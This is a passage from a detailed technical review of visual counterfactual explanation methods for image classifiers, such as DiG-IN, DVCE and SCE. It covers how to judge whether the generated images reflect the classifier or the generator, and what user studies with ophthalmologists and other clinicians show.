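In the most informative comparison, f was a CLIP model that classified images by comparing them with the names of the ImageNet classes, and g was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The CLIP model labelled stone arch bridges "steel arch bridge", waffles "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon". It also gave the label "space bar", which refers to the long key on a keyboard, to an image of the words "space bar" in front of outer space. In each case the image matched parts of the class name but did not show the object it refers to. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a vision transformer revealed much the same mistakes.

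Augustin and colleagues then searched for similar real photographs in LAION-5B, a huge public collection of captioned images. They found many that confirmed the mistakes with bridges and spoons. The evidence for the other two mistakes was weaker, since the ConvNeXt also misclassified some photographs of waffles and very few photographs matched the "space bar" image. The search tool was based on CLIP, so it may have favoured photographs that CLIP models misclassify.

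ImageNet's validation images give a better idea of how common the bridge mistake is. A stone arch bridge belongs to the class "viaduct", and the CLIP model labelled 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge". The researchers made counterfactuals for misclassified bridges, with "viaduct" as the target. In the two published examples, the shape of the arches changed and the confidence in "viaduct" rose to 99%. They conclude that the classifier tells the two classes apart by arch shape. This is plausible, but two examples can't rule out that Stable Diffusion tends to draw viaducts with a certain kind of arch.

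Researchers also compared an adversarially trained vision transformer with an ordinary one. The images that only the robust network recognised had the right shapes but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. When the researchers reversed the objective to favour the ordinary network, the images gained texture and their shapes changed. Robust classifiers thus seem to rely more on shape, so a search that uses only a robust classifier may miss faults that depend on texture.

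Some apparent faults turned out to be in the test data. Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for validation images that EVA02, a classifier with 90.05% accuracy, had misclassified. They found that most of these supposed errors came from wrong labels or from photographs containing several objects, so the classifier's real accuracy is probably higher.

### Changing the background to test a neuron

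DiG-IN can also raise or lower the activation of a single neuron in a classifier's last layer. For these "neuron counterfactuals", it penalises changes to the object and lets the background change, the reverse of its usual rule. Augustin and colleagues tried this on neurons that another group had labelled as spurious. Raising one neuron for "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Changing a neuron for "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. The classifier's confidence in the animals changed greatly even though the animals themselves hardly changed.

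To measure this, the researchers computed heat maps for eight neurons. For the four labelled as spurious, 77% to 86% of the heat map lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four that respond to the object. Because the method protects the object, it pushes activation into the background for both groups. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves, although eight neurons are a small sample.

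Augustin and colleagues say these results strongly suggest that sand and dry grass are harmful in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues, meaning that they are enough to trigger the class on their own. But the crab and the prairie chicken remain in the images, so the images show only that the background affects the classifier's confidence.

A further experiment comes closer to showing this. In images of other classes, the researchers increased a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to water and foam in photographs of great white sharks. The water surface changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark" even though a fireboat or an alligator was still clearly visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

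All these DiG-IN searches can find only faults that show up in images Stable Diffusion can generate, so they may miss a classifier's failures on other kinds of images.

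## How much of the image comes from the classifier, and how much from the image prior?

When human hands appear in a counterfactual for "tench", they may come from the classifier being explained, a helper model or the image generator. Someone who wants to repair the classifier needs to know which. The possible sources depend on the method, and searching directly on a robust classifier leaves the fewest.

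### A robust classifier on its own

In a direct search, the image depends only on the classifier, the budget, the distance and the optimiser. The last three have some effect, since an l1 search missed faults that an l1.5 search revealed. But they contain no information about what a tench looks like, so any recognisable feature must come from the classifier's gradient. The image is therefore about as faithful an explanation of the robust model as a counterfactual can be.

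Few people want to explain the robust model itself, and a comparison in DiG-IN suggests that its explanations may not carry over to an ordinary classifier. Augustin and colleagues started with generated images, most of which a robust vision transformer and an ordinary one both recognised with high confidence. As the search removed the objects' texture but kept their shapes, the ordinary network's confidence fell to zero while the robust network's rose.

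The robust network therefore assigns the class to a shape with almost no texture, but the ordinary one doesn't. A search on the robust network could end at a picture that the ordinary network wouldn't assign to the class, and the picture wouldn't show the texture that the ordinary network needs. The two networks classified most of the initial pictures the same way, so comparing them on those pictures would not have revealed the difference. Earlier studies had already found that robust models rely more on shape, so the result is unlikely to be an artefact of Stable Diffusion. But the search was for the largest possible disagreement, so it doesn't show how often the networks would differ on ordinary photographs.

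One can test a robust model's counterfactual on the ordinary classifier. In the 2023 evaluation of DVCE, other classifiers usually classified the robust ResNet-50's counterfactuals as the target class, but two classifiers can assign the same class based on different features. For example, one might identify a zebra by the layout of its stripes and the other by the fine texture of its coat.

### What the helper adds

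DVCE explains the ordinary classifier directly, but its 30° cone lets the helper tilt each step away from that classifier's gradient. For every 0.87 a step moves along the gradient, it usually moves 0.5 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no first-order effect on the explained classifier's confidence. If the gradient has length 10 and the step has length 0.1, the part along the gradient raises the log-probability by 0.87, to first order, and the perpendicular part raises it by 0. Any other perpendicular direction would have the same first-order effect, so the helper alone determines this part of the step. Yet readable features depend on it. They were often missing when Augustin and colleagues narrowed the cone to 15° or less.

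Limiting each step to 30° doesn't impose a 30° limit on the whole change, so the helper's share of the final image could be larger than its share of each step. DVCE takes about 100 steps. Suppose the ordinary classifier's noisy gradient points in a new, perpendicular direction at each step, while the helper's contribution keeps the same direction. The ordinary classifier's contributions then add up to a length of 0.87 × √100 = 8.7, and the helper's to 0.5 × 100 = 50. If both directions stayed constant, the totals would be 87 and 50. The real case presumably lies between these extremes, and the calculation ignores the denoising and the pull towards the original.

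However, "no first-order effect" applies only to very short steps. Over a longer distance, the classifier's gradient changes, and the helper affects where the search goes next. In the butterfly example, the helper also raised the Swin transformer's confidence in "monarch", so Swin responded to something in the new image that its own gradient had not produced, which could well be the monarch's pattern.

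It could also be noise. In the worst case, the helper draws the monarch that the user sees, while a faint pattern that nobody notices changes Swin's decision. The weak agreement among classifiers in the 2023 evaluation, even with the helper, gives this worry some support. One could test a particular image by blurring away the faint pattern and checking whether Swin still classifies the image as a monarch.

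### Does it matter which helper one uses?

The robust helper does not seem to determine much of the image's content. Augustin and colleagues paired each of three ordinary classifiers (Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet) with each of three robust helpers (the usual ResNet-50 and two transformers, XCiT and DeiT) and tested every pairing on two photographs. All the ordinary classifiers became highly confident in the target class, and changing the helper altered the images about as little as changing the random seed.

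When the researchers explained the three robust networks directly, without a cone, the changes varied from network to network. The changes varied little when the same networks served as helpers, so the cone seems to suppress the influence of each network's particular traits. The helpers also differed in architecture, and the ResNet-50 had first been robust in l2 and the transformers in l-infinity.

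However, swapping the helper classifiers can show only how they differ. All three learned ImageNet's classes, and the same kind of fine-tuning made them robust in several norms. If all three associate "tench" with hands, the hands will remain after every swap. The diffusion model also stayed the same throughout. The comparison covers only two photographs, and the researchers judged the differences by eye rather than measuring them.

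A more demanding test would use a helper known to rely on a spurious feature. For example, one could train the helper on photographs in which every monarch has a red dot in one corner, then use it to explain a classifier trained without such dots. Any red dot in the counterfactuals would have to come from the helper. The watermark on apples is a natural version of this test. DVCE drew text when explaining the robust ResNet-50 but not when explaining Swin or ConvNeXt, although the robust ResNet-50 is the default helper for both. At least one of the helper's spurious features therefore did not carry over, which is better evidence for DVCE than the similarity between images made with different helpers.

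### The class name in the prompt

DiG-IN needs no robust helper, but it includes the name of the target class in Stable Diffusion's prompt. By the formula for classifier guidance, this has the same effect as adding a classifier's gradient to the image prior, though nobody trained Stable Diffusion as a classifier. Text-to-image models usually amplify this gradient, for example by a factor of 3. The class name therefore acts as a kind of helper, but its gradient is not restricted to a cone.

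In the DVCE paper, Augustin and colleagues criticised an earlier method for giving the generator the class. In DiG-IN, they accept the risk of doing this themselves to get a better starting image. They say they want to use the extensive knowledge in Stable Diffusion, but acknowledge that the prompt edit alone changes more of the image than necessary.

This suggests comparing DiG-IN's counterfactuals with both the original photograph and the edited image before optimisation. If a cat's ears are already in the edited image, they came from the generator, and the classifier's influence can show only in what changes afterwards. If the only later change is a slight shift in colour, the ears are poor evidence of what the classifier relies on, however convincing the final picture looks.

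The disagreement images are less ambiguous. Their prompt also contains the class name, but both classifiers receive the same initial image and usually classify it correctly. Stable Diffusion's image prior doesn't depend on which classifier the search favours, so a consistent loss of texture has to come from the difference between the classifiers.

### Why a readable image is not enough

Even if one could perfectly separate the contributions of the classifier and the image prior, a deeper problem would remain. The gradient of an ideal classifier depends only on how images of the different classes are distributed, and a good generator learns the same distribution. With a nearly ideal classifier, both would therefore add the same stripes to a horse, and the image could not show which of them the stripes came from.

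*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), by Srinivas and Fleuret, makes a related connection for gradient maps. Like Grathwohl and colleagues, they read the raw class scores f_i as log-densities. Adding noise η to an image x then changes the density by the factor

p(x + η | i) / p(x | i) = exp(f_i(x + η) − f_i(x)).

On this reading, a gradient map of the raw score shows how to make the image more typical of the class according to the network, but not necessarily what separates that class from the others. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Training the scores to match the data's density reduced this problem, as did penalizing the length of the gradient, while a penalty with the opposite aim made it worse. A clear gradient map may therefore reflect how well the network models images in general.

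The usual reply is that counterfactuals are for finding faults, where the classifier departs from the ideal. This is a good reply, because unexpected content is much stronger evidence about the classifier than expected content. Suppose the generator and helper would put stripes in 90% of images aimed at "zebra" if the classifier didn't rely on stripes, and in 95% if it did. Seeing stripes then multiplies the odds that the classifier relies on them by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Now suppose they would add a diver's cage to 2% of images aimed at "white shark" if the classifier didn't rely on cages, and to 60% if it did. Seeing a cage then multiplies the odds that the classifier relies on cages by 30.

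The 2% is probably too low if the helper was trained on the same photographs of sharks. The reply also depends on faults being departures from the data, and many are not. If most white sharks in the training set appear behind bars, the best classifier for that set will use the bars, and a generator trained on the same set will draw them. Using the bars is a fault only when the classifier is judged on the sharks that people want it to recognise. To distinguish the classifier's tendencies from the generator's, one needs a case in which the right answer is known in advance.

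### What the usual scores leave out

FID and realism ratings depend only on the images, so they stay the same whichever classifier the images are meant to explain. The classifier's confidence depends on the classifier, but adversarial noise can also raise it. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Three methods were used to turn a 9 into a 7, and the network classified each result as a 7 with high confidence. The plain search by Wachter and colleagues left the 9 almost unchanged. A method designed to reduce the network's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE, which searches through the inputs of a separate generator, produced a plausible 7.

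REVISE would produce the more realistic image in most comparisons, but the 7 it generates also depends on what the generator had learned about digits. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that such methods move the task of finding a realistic explanation from the classifier to the generator. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, go further and prefer a counterfactual that shows the right feature, even if it is ugly, to a beautiful one that doesn't show it.

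### Planting a shortcut

One way to know what an explanation should show is to plant a feature in the training data that predicts the class. Bender and colleagues added a mark resembling a copyright tag to portraits so that it correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier to recognise smiles. They also made artificial images of a square whose brightness determined the class. The background's brightness usually matched the class too, and the network learned to rely on the background instead because it covers more of the image. In a medical example, they used tissue samples from two hospitals and selected the data so that all the malignant samples came from one of them.

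They measured faithfulness in two ways. For the non-adversarial rate, they trained a copy of the explained classifier to imitate its answers, starting from different random weights, and counted how many successful counterfactuals also changed the copy's decision. A pattern that exploits particular weights should fail on the copy. The dominant rate is how often the counterfactuals change the dominant feature, divided by how often that feature dominates. If the background dominates in 80% of cases but changes in 40% of the counterfactuals, the rate is 50%.

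The table compares ACE, two other diffusion methods (DiME and FastDiME), and the researchers' own Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). All the classifiers being explained are ResNet-18 networks.

| Planted shortcut | Measure | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tag on portraits | decision changed | 34.0% | 88.5% | 57.5% | 94.0% |
| | non-adversarial rate | 55.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 100.0% |
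| | dominant rate | 70.0% | 74.7% | 86.6% | 81.7% |
| background of square | decision changed | 3.4% | 31.9% | 24.0% | 100.0% |
| | non-adversarial rate | 100.0% | 28.4% | 36.7% | 96.1% |
| | dominant rate | 36.7% | 0.0% | 7.4% | 103.9% |
| hospital | decision changed | 56.5% | 93.0% | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| | non-adversarial rate | 29.2% | 44.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| | dominant rate | 12.8% | 2.1% | 64.5% | 64.8% |

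DiME changed the classifier's decision for almost a third of the squares, but never changed the background in the way the dominant rate measures. Those counterfactuals are valid, but they don't reveal the fault. ACE's perfect non-adversarial rate on the same task means little because it is based on the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded. Using a diffusion model therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Bender and colleagues explain that a classifier's output can vary erratically even among similar, natural-looking images, and a search for the smallest change will tend to find these variations.

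SCE avoids such variations by following the gradients of a smoother substitute, trained to imitate the explained classifier on altered images, including adversarially attacked ones. The search stops only when the original classifier changes its decision. Like DVCE, SCE therefore uses a second, robust model, but SCE's is trained on the explained classifier's outputs. This seems better than using an independent model, which can introduce its own biases. On the squares, SCE without the substitute changed the decision in only 2% of cases. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%.

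The non-adversarial rate probably favours SCE somewhat, because the substitute that guides the search and the copy used to evaluate the result were both trained to imitate the same classifier. The rate also can't detect content that comes from the generator. If a generator draws perfect stripes, any decent copy of a zebra classifier will label the image a zebra, whether or not the original relied on stripes.

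*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) adapts these measures to graphs, which represent data as nodes joined by links. It also explicitly requires stability, meaning that most inputs close to a counterfactual should also have the new class. A robust classifier's high-confidence counterfactuals should usually meet this requirement, since small changes to the input rarely alter its decisions.

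Another test is whether the explanations help repair the classifier. A program that knows the right answers stands in for the user, corrects the counterfactuals' labels and retrains the classifier on them. The "gain" is the share of errors on unbiased test images that retraining removes. If 40% of the answers were wrong before and 10% afterwards, the gain is 75%. On the squares, the gain was 93.4% for SCE, 9.3% for DiME, 0.0% for ACE and −3.3% for FastDiME. With the tag on portraits, it was 69.6% for SCE and 37.8% for ACE. This is good evidence that SCE shows changes the classifier depends on, although its counterfactuals are also more varied, which should help the retraining too.

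Bender and colleagues did not test DVCE, DiG-IN or any other method that uses a prompt, and their tasks have only two classes. Repeating these experiments with those methods would be valuable, because a class name such as "smiling" in the prompt strongly biases a generator toward drawing a smile, even if the classifier uses only the tag.

### A false counterfactual can be faithful

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) use planted shortcuts to compare ways of repairing classifiers. Their portraits have a watermark that is usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. Given the target "smiling", SCE may change the mouth or only darken the watermark. Delzer and Bender call the first result a true counterfactual and the second a false one.

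A counterfactual is "false" here if the person still isn't smiling. If the classifier relies on the watermark, a faithful counterfactual will be false in this sense. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that are true. Suppose a classifier relies on the watermark in 90% of its decisions. A faithful method would mostly change the watermark, so its feedback accuracy would be about 10%. A generator that always drew a smile could reach 100% and hide the classifier's reliance on the watermark. Feedback accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to track a classifier's repair with one trustworthy method, but a poor way to choose between methods, because an unfaithful method can score higher than a faithful one.

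The repair method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds the false counterfactuals to the training set after a teacher, either a person or an unbiased network, restores their original labels. In the symmetric version of the data, the 800 training images include 392 smiling faces with a bold watermark and 392 unsmiling ones with a faint watermark, but only 8 of each opposite combination. Adding 200 unsmiling faces whose watermark SCE has darkened would increase the number of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark from 8 to 208. The watermark would then predict the class much less reliably, and retraining would push the classifier towards relying on the mouth.

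Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on artificial squares, two versions of the portraits, tissue samples and microscope images of ovarian follicles. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation improved performance on new data most consistently. This is indirect evidence that SCE is faithful, because adding images with an irrelevant change would not have weakened the shortcut. But SCE was the only counterfactual method used, so the study cannot show that others are less faithful. Bender helped develop SCE and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

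### Comparing the image with what the classifier has learned

Testing with planted shortcuts requires training a special classifier, but Altmeyer and colleagues propose a measure that works on existing ones. Like Grathwohl and colleagues, they treat the classifier as a probability density over images. To generate samples of the target class, they start from random inputs and follow the gradient of the raw class score, with added noise. A counterfactual's "unfaithfulness" is its average distance from these samples, and its "implausibility" is its average distance from real examples of the target class. Lower values are better for both.

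Their own method, ECCCo, needs no separate generator. It minimises the usual classification loss and the distance from the original, plus penalties on the counterfactual's energy and the classifier's uncertainty. The table shows results on Californian housing data for two sets of classifiers, one with ordinary training and the other made up of joint energy-based models like JEM.

| Classifiers | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
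|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | plain search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| joint energy-based | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | plain search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary classifiers, REVISE's results were much more plausible than ECCCo's but less faithful. For the classifiers that had learned the data well, the two methods were almost equal on faithfulness and fairly close on plausibility. This fits the argument about ideal classifiers, since a generator barely reduces faithfulness when the classifier has learned much the same thing as the generator.

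The measure is less useful for images. On handwritten digits, unfaithfulness ranged only from 0.243 to 0.250 across five methods and two networks, while implausibility ranged from 0.289 to 0.420. The samples from an ordinary network probably look like noise, so any clean digit would be about equally far from them. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure, because its energy penalty pushes the counterfactual towards the kind of input the measure compares it with.

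A more basic objection is that the class probabilities don't determine the density, because adding the same number to all of an image's raw scores changes its density but not its class probabilities. Two classifiers with identical class probabilities for every image could therefore assign different faithfulness scores to the same counterfactual. The measure is most convincing for classifiers trained to model the density, such as joint energy-based models, and least convincing for the ordinary classifiers that most people want to explain.

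### Randomising the classifier

Another test is to replace the explained classifier with an untrained one. If the method still produces a convincing zebra, the zebra can't come from the classifier. In the 2023 evaluation, DVCE's helper still supplied meaningful directions in this test. The helper may not provide the same features when it works with a trained classifier, whose gradients may compete with it. But the result shows that a recognisable target class is not enough evidence that the trained classifier shaped the image.

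The result from a random classifier is therefore most useful as a baseline. If people recognise the target class in 80% of the images made with the trained classifier and 60% of those made with a random one, the helper and generator alone can account for much of the success. For DiG-IN, the baseline should include the prompt edit.

Swapping two labels would test even more clearly whether the classifier or the added model has more influence on the image when the two conflict. A classifier trained on the swapped labels would call every horse a "zebra" and every zebra a "horse". If the target is "zebra", a faithful method should then turn a picture of a zebra into a horse. A robust helper with the correct labels would instead push the image towards a zebra, as would a prompt containing the word "zebra".

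### Counterfactuals without a classifier

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, want to remove the classifier's influence altogether, because its shortcuts and badly calibrated confidence can produce changes that don't reflect the real difference between two groups of images. Their method learns directly from the groups, such as brain scans with and without tumours.

An encoder turns each scan into a list of numbers w for StyleGAN2, an image generator. A second network splits w into two parts that add up to it. The common part c should contain what the groups share, such as the shape of the brain, and the salient part s should contain what distinguishes them. During training, another network learns to predict the group from the common part, and the splitting network learns to prevent this. To create a counterfactual, the generator combines the common part of one scan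 with the salient part of a scan from the other group. This takes 0.25 seconds per image.

The separation works fairly well. A simple classifier identified the group correctly in 95% of cases from the salient part and in 58% from the common part. Perfect separation would give 100% and 50%. After the swap and a step that restores fine detail, a separate classifier assigned 91.4% of the brain scans to the intended group.

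He and Gori's results are better described as explanations of the data than as explanations that don't depend on a particular model, which is how they present them, because the results can't show why any given classifier made its decision. The method avoids faults that the classifier adds, but not those already in the data. If nearly all the tumour scans came from one hospital, the scanner's characteristics would distinguish the groups and could end up in the salient part. The method may still be the right choice for someone studying a disease, because a classifier's peculiarities are only a nuisance in that work.

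The two approaches could also be used together. A classifier-free counterfactual shows a typical difference between the groups, while a classifier-based one shows a change that alters the decision. If the first adds a tumour and the second only darkens a corner of the scan, it is worth checking whether the classifier wrongly relies on that corner.

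## Do these explanations help clinicians and other users?

Researchers at Tübingen have tested eye doctors with counterfactual images of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The doctors could hardly tell the best of these images from real photographs. There is much less evidence on whether such images help anyone diagnose a disease or notice a classifier's mistake.

### Averaging a plain and a robust classifier

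Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Its signs in a photograph include microaneurysms (tiny red dots where a blood vessel bulges), haemorrhages (bleeding) and exudates (yellowish deposits). Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, trained a plain and a robust ResNet-50 to recognise moderate or worse disease. The robust network had more readable gradients but was much less accurate, which they consider unacceptable in a clinic. They therefore averaged the two networks' probabilities:

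p_average = ½ · (p_plain + p_robust).

The table shows accuracy on photographs from Kaggle, the collection used for training, and from Messidor, another collection. The attack could change each photograph by an l2 distance of at most 0.1. The last column shows how well the 4% of pixels that changed most in an l1.5 counterfactual match the lesions outlined in 41 photographs, with 1 being a perfect match.

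| Classifier | Accuracy, Kaggle | Accuracy, Messidor | Under attack, Kaggle | Overlap with lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 89.5% | 89.5% | 15.2% | 0.07 |
| robust | 78.4% | 66.1% | 66.6% | 0.13 |
| average | 89.7% | 87.9% | 19.4% | 0.13 |

The average kept nearly all of the plain network's accuracy and matched the robust network's overlap of 0.13. That overlap is low, but two standard saliency methods scored only slightly higher, at 0.14 and 0.15.

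When the researchers pushed a photograph towards "diseased", new lesions appeared, with more of them at larger budgets. The most natural images came from an l4 distance, which favours spreading the change even more than l2 does. Pushing a diseased photograph towards "healthy" smoothed out the main lesions and exudates, but the search often covered lesions with artificial blood vessels instead. In one example, the search left an artefact around the optic nerve unchanged, which is a good sign because the artefact is unrelated to the disease.

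The two networks in the average may respond to different changes in the image, however. The average can reach 99% only if both networks are at least 98% confident. A faint adversarial pattern can raise the plain network's confidence that far, while the robust network probably needs visible lesions. The overlap scores are consistent with this, since the average's scores matched the robust network's to two decimals with every method tested, although its accuracy was close to the plain network's. The lesions do explain the averaged classifier, which a clinic could use, but they are weak evidence about the plain network, which seems to provide most of the accuracy.

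### Can ophthalmologists spot the generated image?

In *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023), much the same group switched to DVCE. They trained a diffusion model on retinal photographs and used a robust network as the helper for a plain one, with the usual 30° cone. The plain network again classified more accurately, averaging 80.7% across healthy and diseased photographs, compared with 74.4% for the robust one.

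The diffusion model added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy photographs when guided by the plain network alone, and clear ones when guided by the robust network, either alone or through the cone. It removed lesions even when guided only by the plain network. A removed lesion is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than an added one, because the diffusion model seems to need little guidance to remove lesions.

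In a test of realism, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers viewed three photographs at a time, two real and one generated, for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the generated one. They were right in 36.3% of trials with DVCE, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, but the ophthalmologists spotted 90.4% of the counterfactuals from a direct search. Picking out the generated image is a stricter test than judging whether an image looks realistic, as participants did in the earlier studies with 18 and 20 people. The photographs were only 224 by 224 pixels, though, and participants might have spotted more of the generated ones at a larger size.

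A generated photograph can look real but show the wrong signs of disease. In the journal version, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025), five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed disease serious enough for a referral. Their answers matched the label for 81% of the real photographs and the intended class for 78% of the generated ones.

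The difference is not significant, but the study is too small to show that the two kinds of image are equally easy to grade. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65. If the figure for real photographs is 81%, that interval corresponds to between 64% and 88% for generated ones. The researchers also chose generated photographs that more than five participants had taken for real in the first test, so the result applies to the method's more convincing images.

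The two tests show that DVCE can generate plausible signs of diabetic retinopathy, at least in its milder stages. In a version with five classes (healthy and four stages of disease), DVCE mostly added only a few scattered haemorrhages when the target was one of the two most severe stages, and the plain classifier's confidence in the target stayed below 25%. Ilanchezian and colleagues attribute this mainly to the small number of severe cases in the data.

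DVCE was also less convincing on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists spotted generated scans more often than chance in every class, including 66.7% of those meant to look healthy. In these scans, the method had filled the cavities left by disease with normal-looking tissue but had not restored the normal thickness of the layers. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have learned to judge by texture and ignore thickness, although the diffusion model could also be at fault. If they are right about the classifier, the abnormal thickness is useful because it reveals a shortcut that a better generator would have hidden by correcting it.

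### A realistic lesion that the classifier did not use

Suppose most of the diseased photographs in a training set came from one camera, which gives them a slightly warmer tint, and the classifier relies on the tint. A counterfactual for "diseased" might gain the tint along with a few haemorrhages supplied by the helper or the diffusion model. An ophthalmologist would notice the haemorrhages, recognise them as a sign of the disease and conclude that the classifier relies on them. The doctor would then have a reason to trust the classifier, even though it might miss haemorrhages in photographs from another camera.

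Medical expertise offers little protection here. Anyone can see that something is wrong when a counterfactual for "bee" contains only flowers, but an ophthalmologist expects haemorrhages in a diseased eye and may not question a counterfactual that adds them. The tests described above can't detect the problem either, because the participants judged the photographs and not the classifier. For a single image, one could remove only the haemorrhages from the counterfactual and run the classifier again. If the output is still "diseased", the haemorrhages were not needed to change the classifier's decision.

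Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, provide a rough measure of how far the disease features a generator learns can differ from those a classifier uses. They trained a generator to turn X-rays of healthy lungs into X-rays of lungs with pneumonia, and the reverse. When the generator learned only from the two sets of X-rays, 37.8% of its images changed the decision of a pneumonia classifier that was 91.7% accurate. Including the classifier's output in the training objective raised this to 94.7%. A changed decision makes an image a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't prove that the visible change in the lungs caused it. Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022), in *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, warn that counterfactual methods are prone to altering irrelevant features, particularly when the classifier's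 confidence is badly calibrated.

Generated lesions are safer as test cases than as explanations. *RoentMod* uses a text prompt to add a disease to a normal chest X-ray, then measures how existing classifiers' predictions change for several conditions. If adding one disease also raises the score for an unrelated one, the classifier may have learned a shortcut. The test excludes X-rays that readers labelled unrealistic or that showed an additional, unintended disease. Realism is the right requirement for this test because the X-ray only has to show a known disease, not the classifier's reasons.

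### Do counterfactuals help people find a bias?

Mertes and colleagues also asked people without medical expertise to predict the pneumonia classifier's decisions, and analyzed the results from 118 of them. Each participant saw either counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heat map. No group saw only X-rays with the classifier's answers, so we can't tell from this study whether counterfactuals are better than examples without explanations.

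Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues made that comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022). They generated images of two imaginary animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which are made of eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, the animals' colour and block shape were also linked to the class, so the classifier learned to use both. The researchers knew what the classifier relied on because they could change one attribute at a time and measure the effect.

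Of 240 participants, all with an academic degree but no knowledge of the images, 192 gave usable answers. Each saw one kind of explanation and rated five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The baseline was a grid of 50 images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score. The counterfactuals came from an invertible network, which can turn its internal features back into an image exactly. To make each counterfactual, the researchers shifted the features in the direction that raises the score for a class, then turned them back into an image, so they needed no separate generator.

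| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier | Correct with image grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| leg position | yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| colour | yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| block shape | yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| background | no | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| posture | no | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| all five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

The overall difference of 3.7 points was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which many missed in the grid because both animals came in every colour. But they also led more people to call the background relevant when it wasn't. The background had changed very slightly in the counterfactuals, and 12 of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this concluded that the classifier used it. Changing only the background did flip 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, though in no consistent direction. The single-attribute comparisons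 were not part of the registered plan, so they are less reliable than the overall result. A third group, which saw image regions that the network represents in similar ways, got 32.2% right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The mistake about the background matters for DVCE and similar methods because they redraw fine detail throughout the image, giving users many more incidental changes to misread. Photographs of real objects could also be harder or easier than the imaginary animals, since people bring their own expectations to them. Even when users find a bias, they may not act on it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

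The evidence about doctors concerns AI explanations in general and is not encouraging. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for an AI system to explain its diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the relevant area combined with a written report, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the methods tested.

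*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a larger study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The explanations therefore failed as a safeguard, but the drop in accuracy combines their effect with that of the biased predictions, so it doesn't prove that they did harm.

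The two retinal user studies did not test whether counterfactuals help ophthalmologists reject a classifier's wrong diagnoses without also rejecting correct ones. An experiment could test this by giving some ophthalmologists only the classifier's diagnosis and others the diagnosis with a counterfactual, including cases in which the classifier is wrong, and comparing how often each group rejects wrong and correct diagnoses.

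### Building the change from the classifier's own evidence

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, give up realism as a goal. They want to know what small change makes a classifier answer "diseased", even if no disease would look like that. Their method uses no generator, helper or gradient, and works only from "healthy" to "diseased":

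1. For each training image that the classifier calls diseased, a program called ReX covers parts of the image and searches for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the classification when everything else is masked. A "complete" explanation must also be necessary, so masking only those pixels changes the classification.
2. Given a new image that the classifier calls healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and takes the pixel values from its explanation.
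3. It places a small rectangle on the new image, either where the explanation was centred or where a clinician chooses, and moves the pixel values inside it step by step towards the nearest values from the explanation.
4. It stops when the classifier answers "diseased". If that doesn't happen, it tries a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labeled negative. With complete explanations, it changed the classifier's decision for 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and for 67% of the skin images within 0.48. *GANterfactual*'s method and a diffusion method changed the images much more. On the skin images, they succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, sometimes by replacing the whole lesion.

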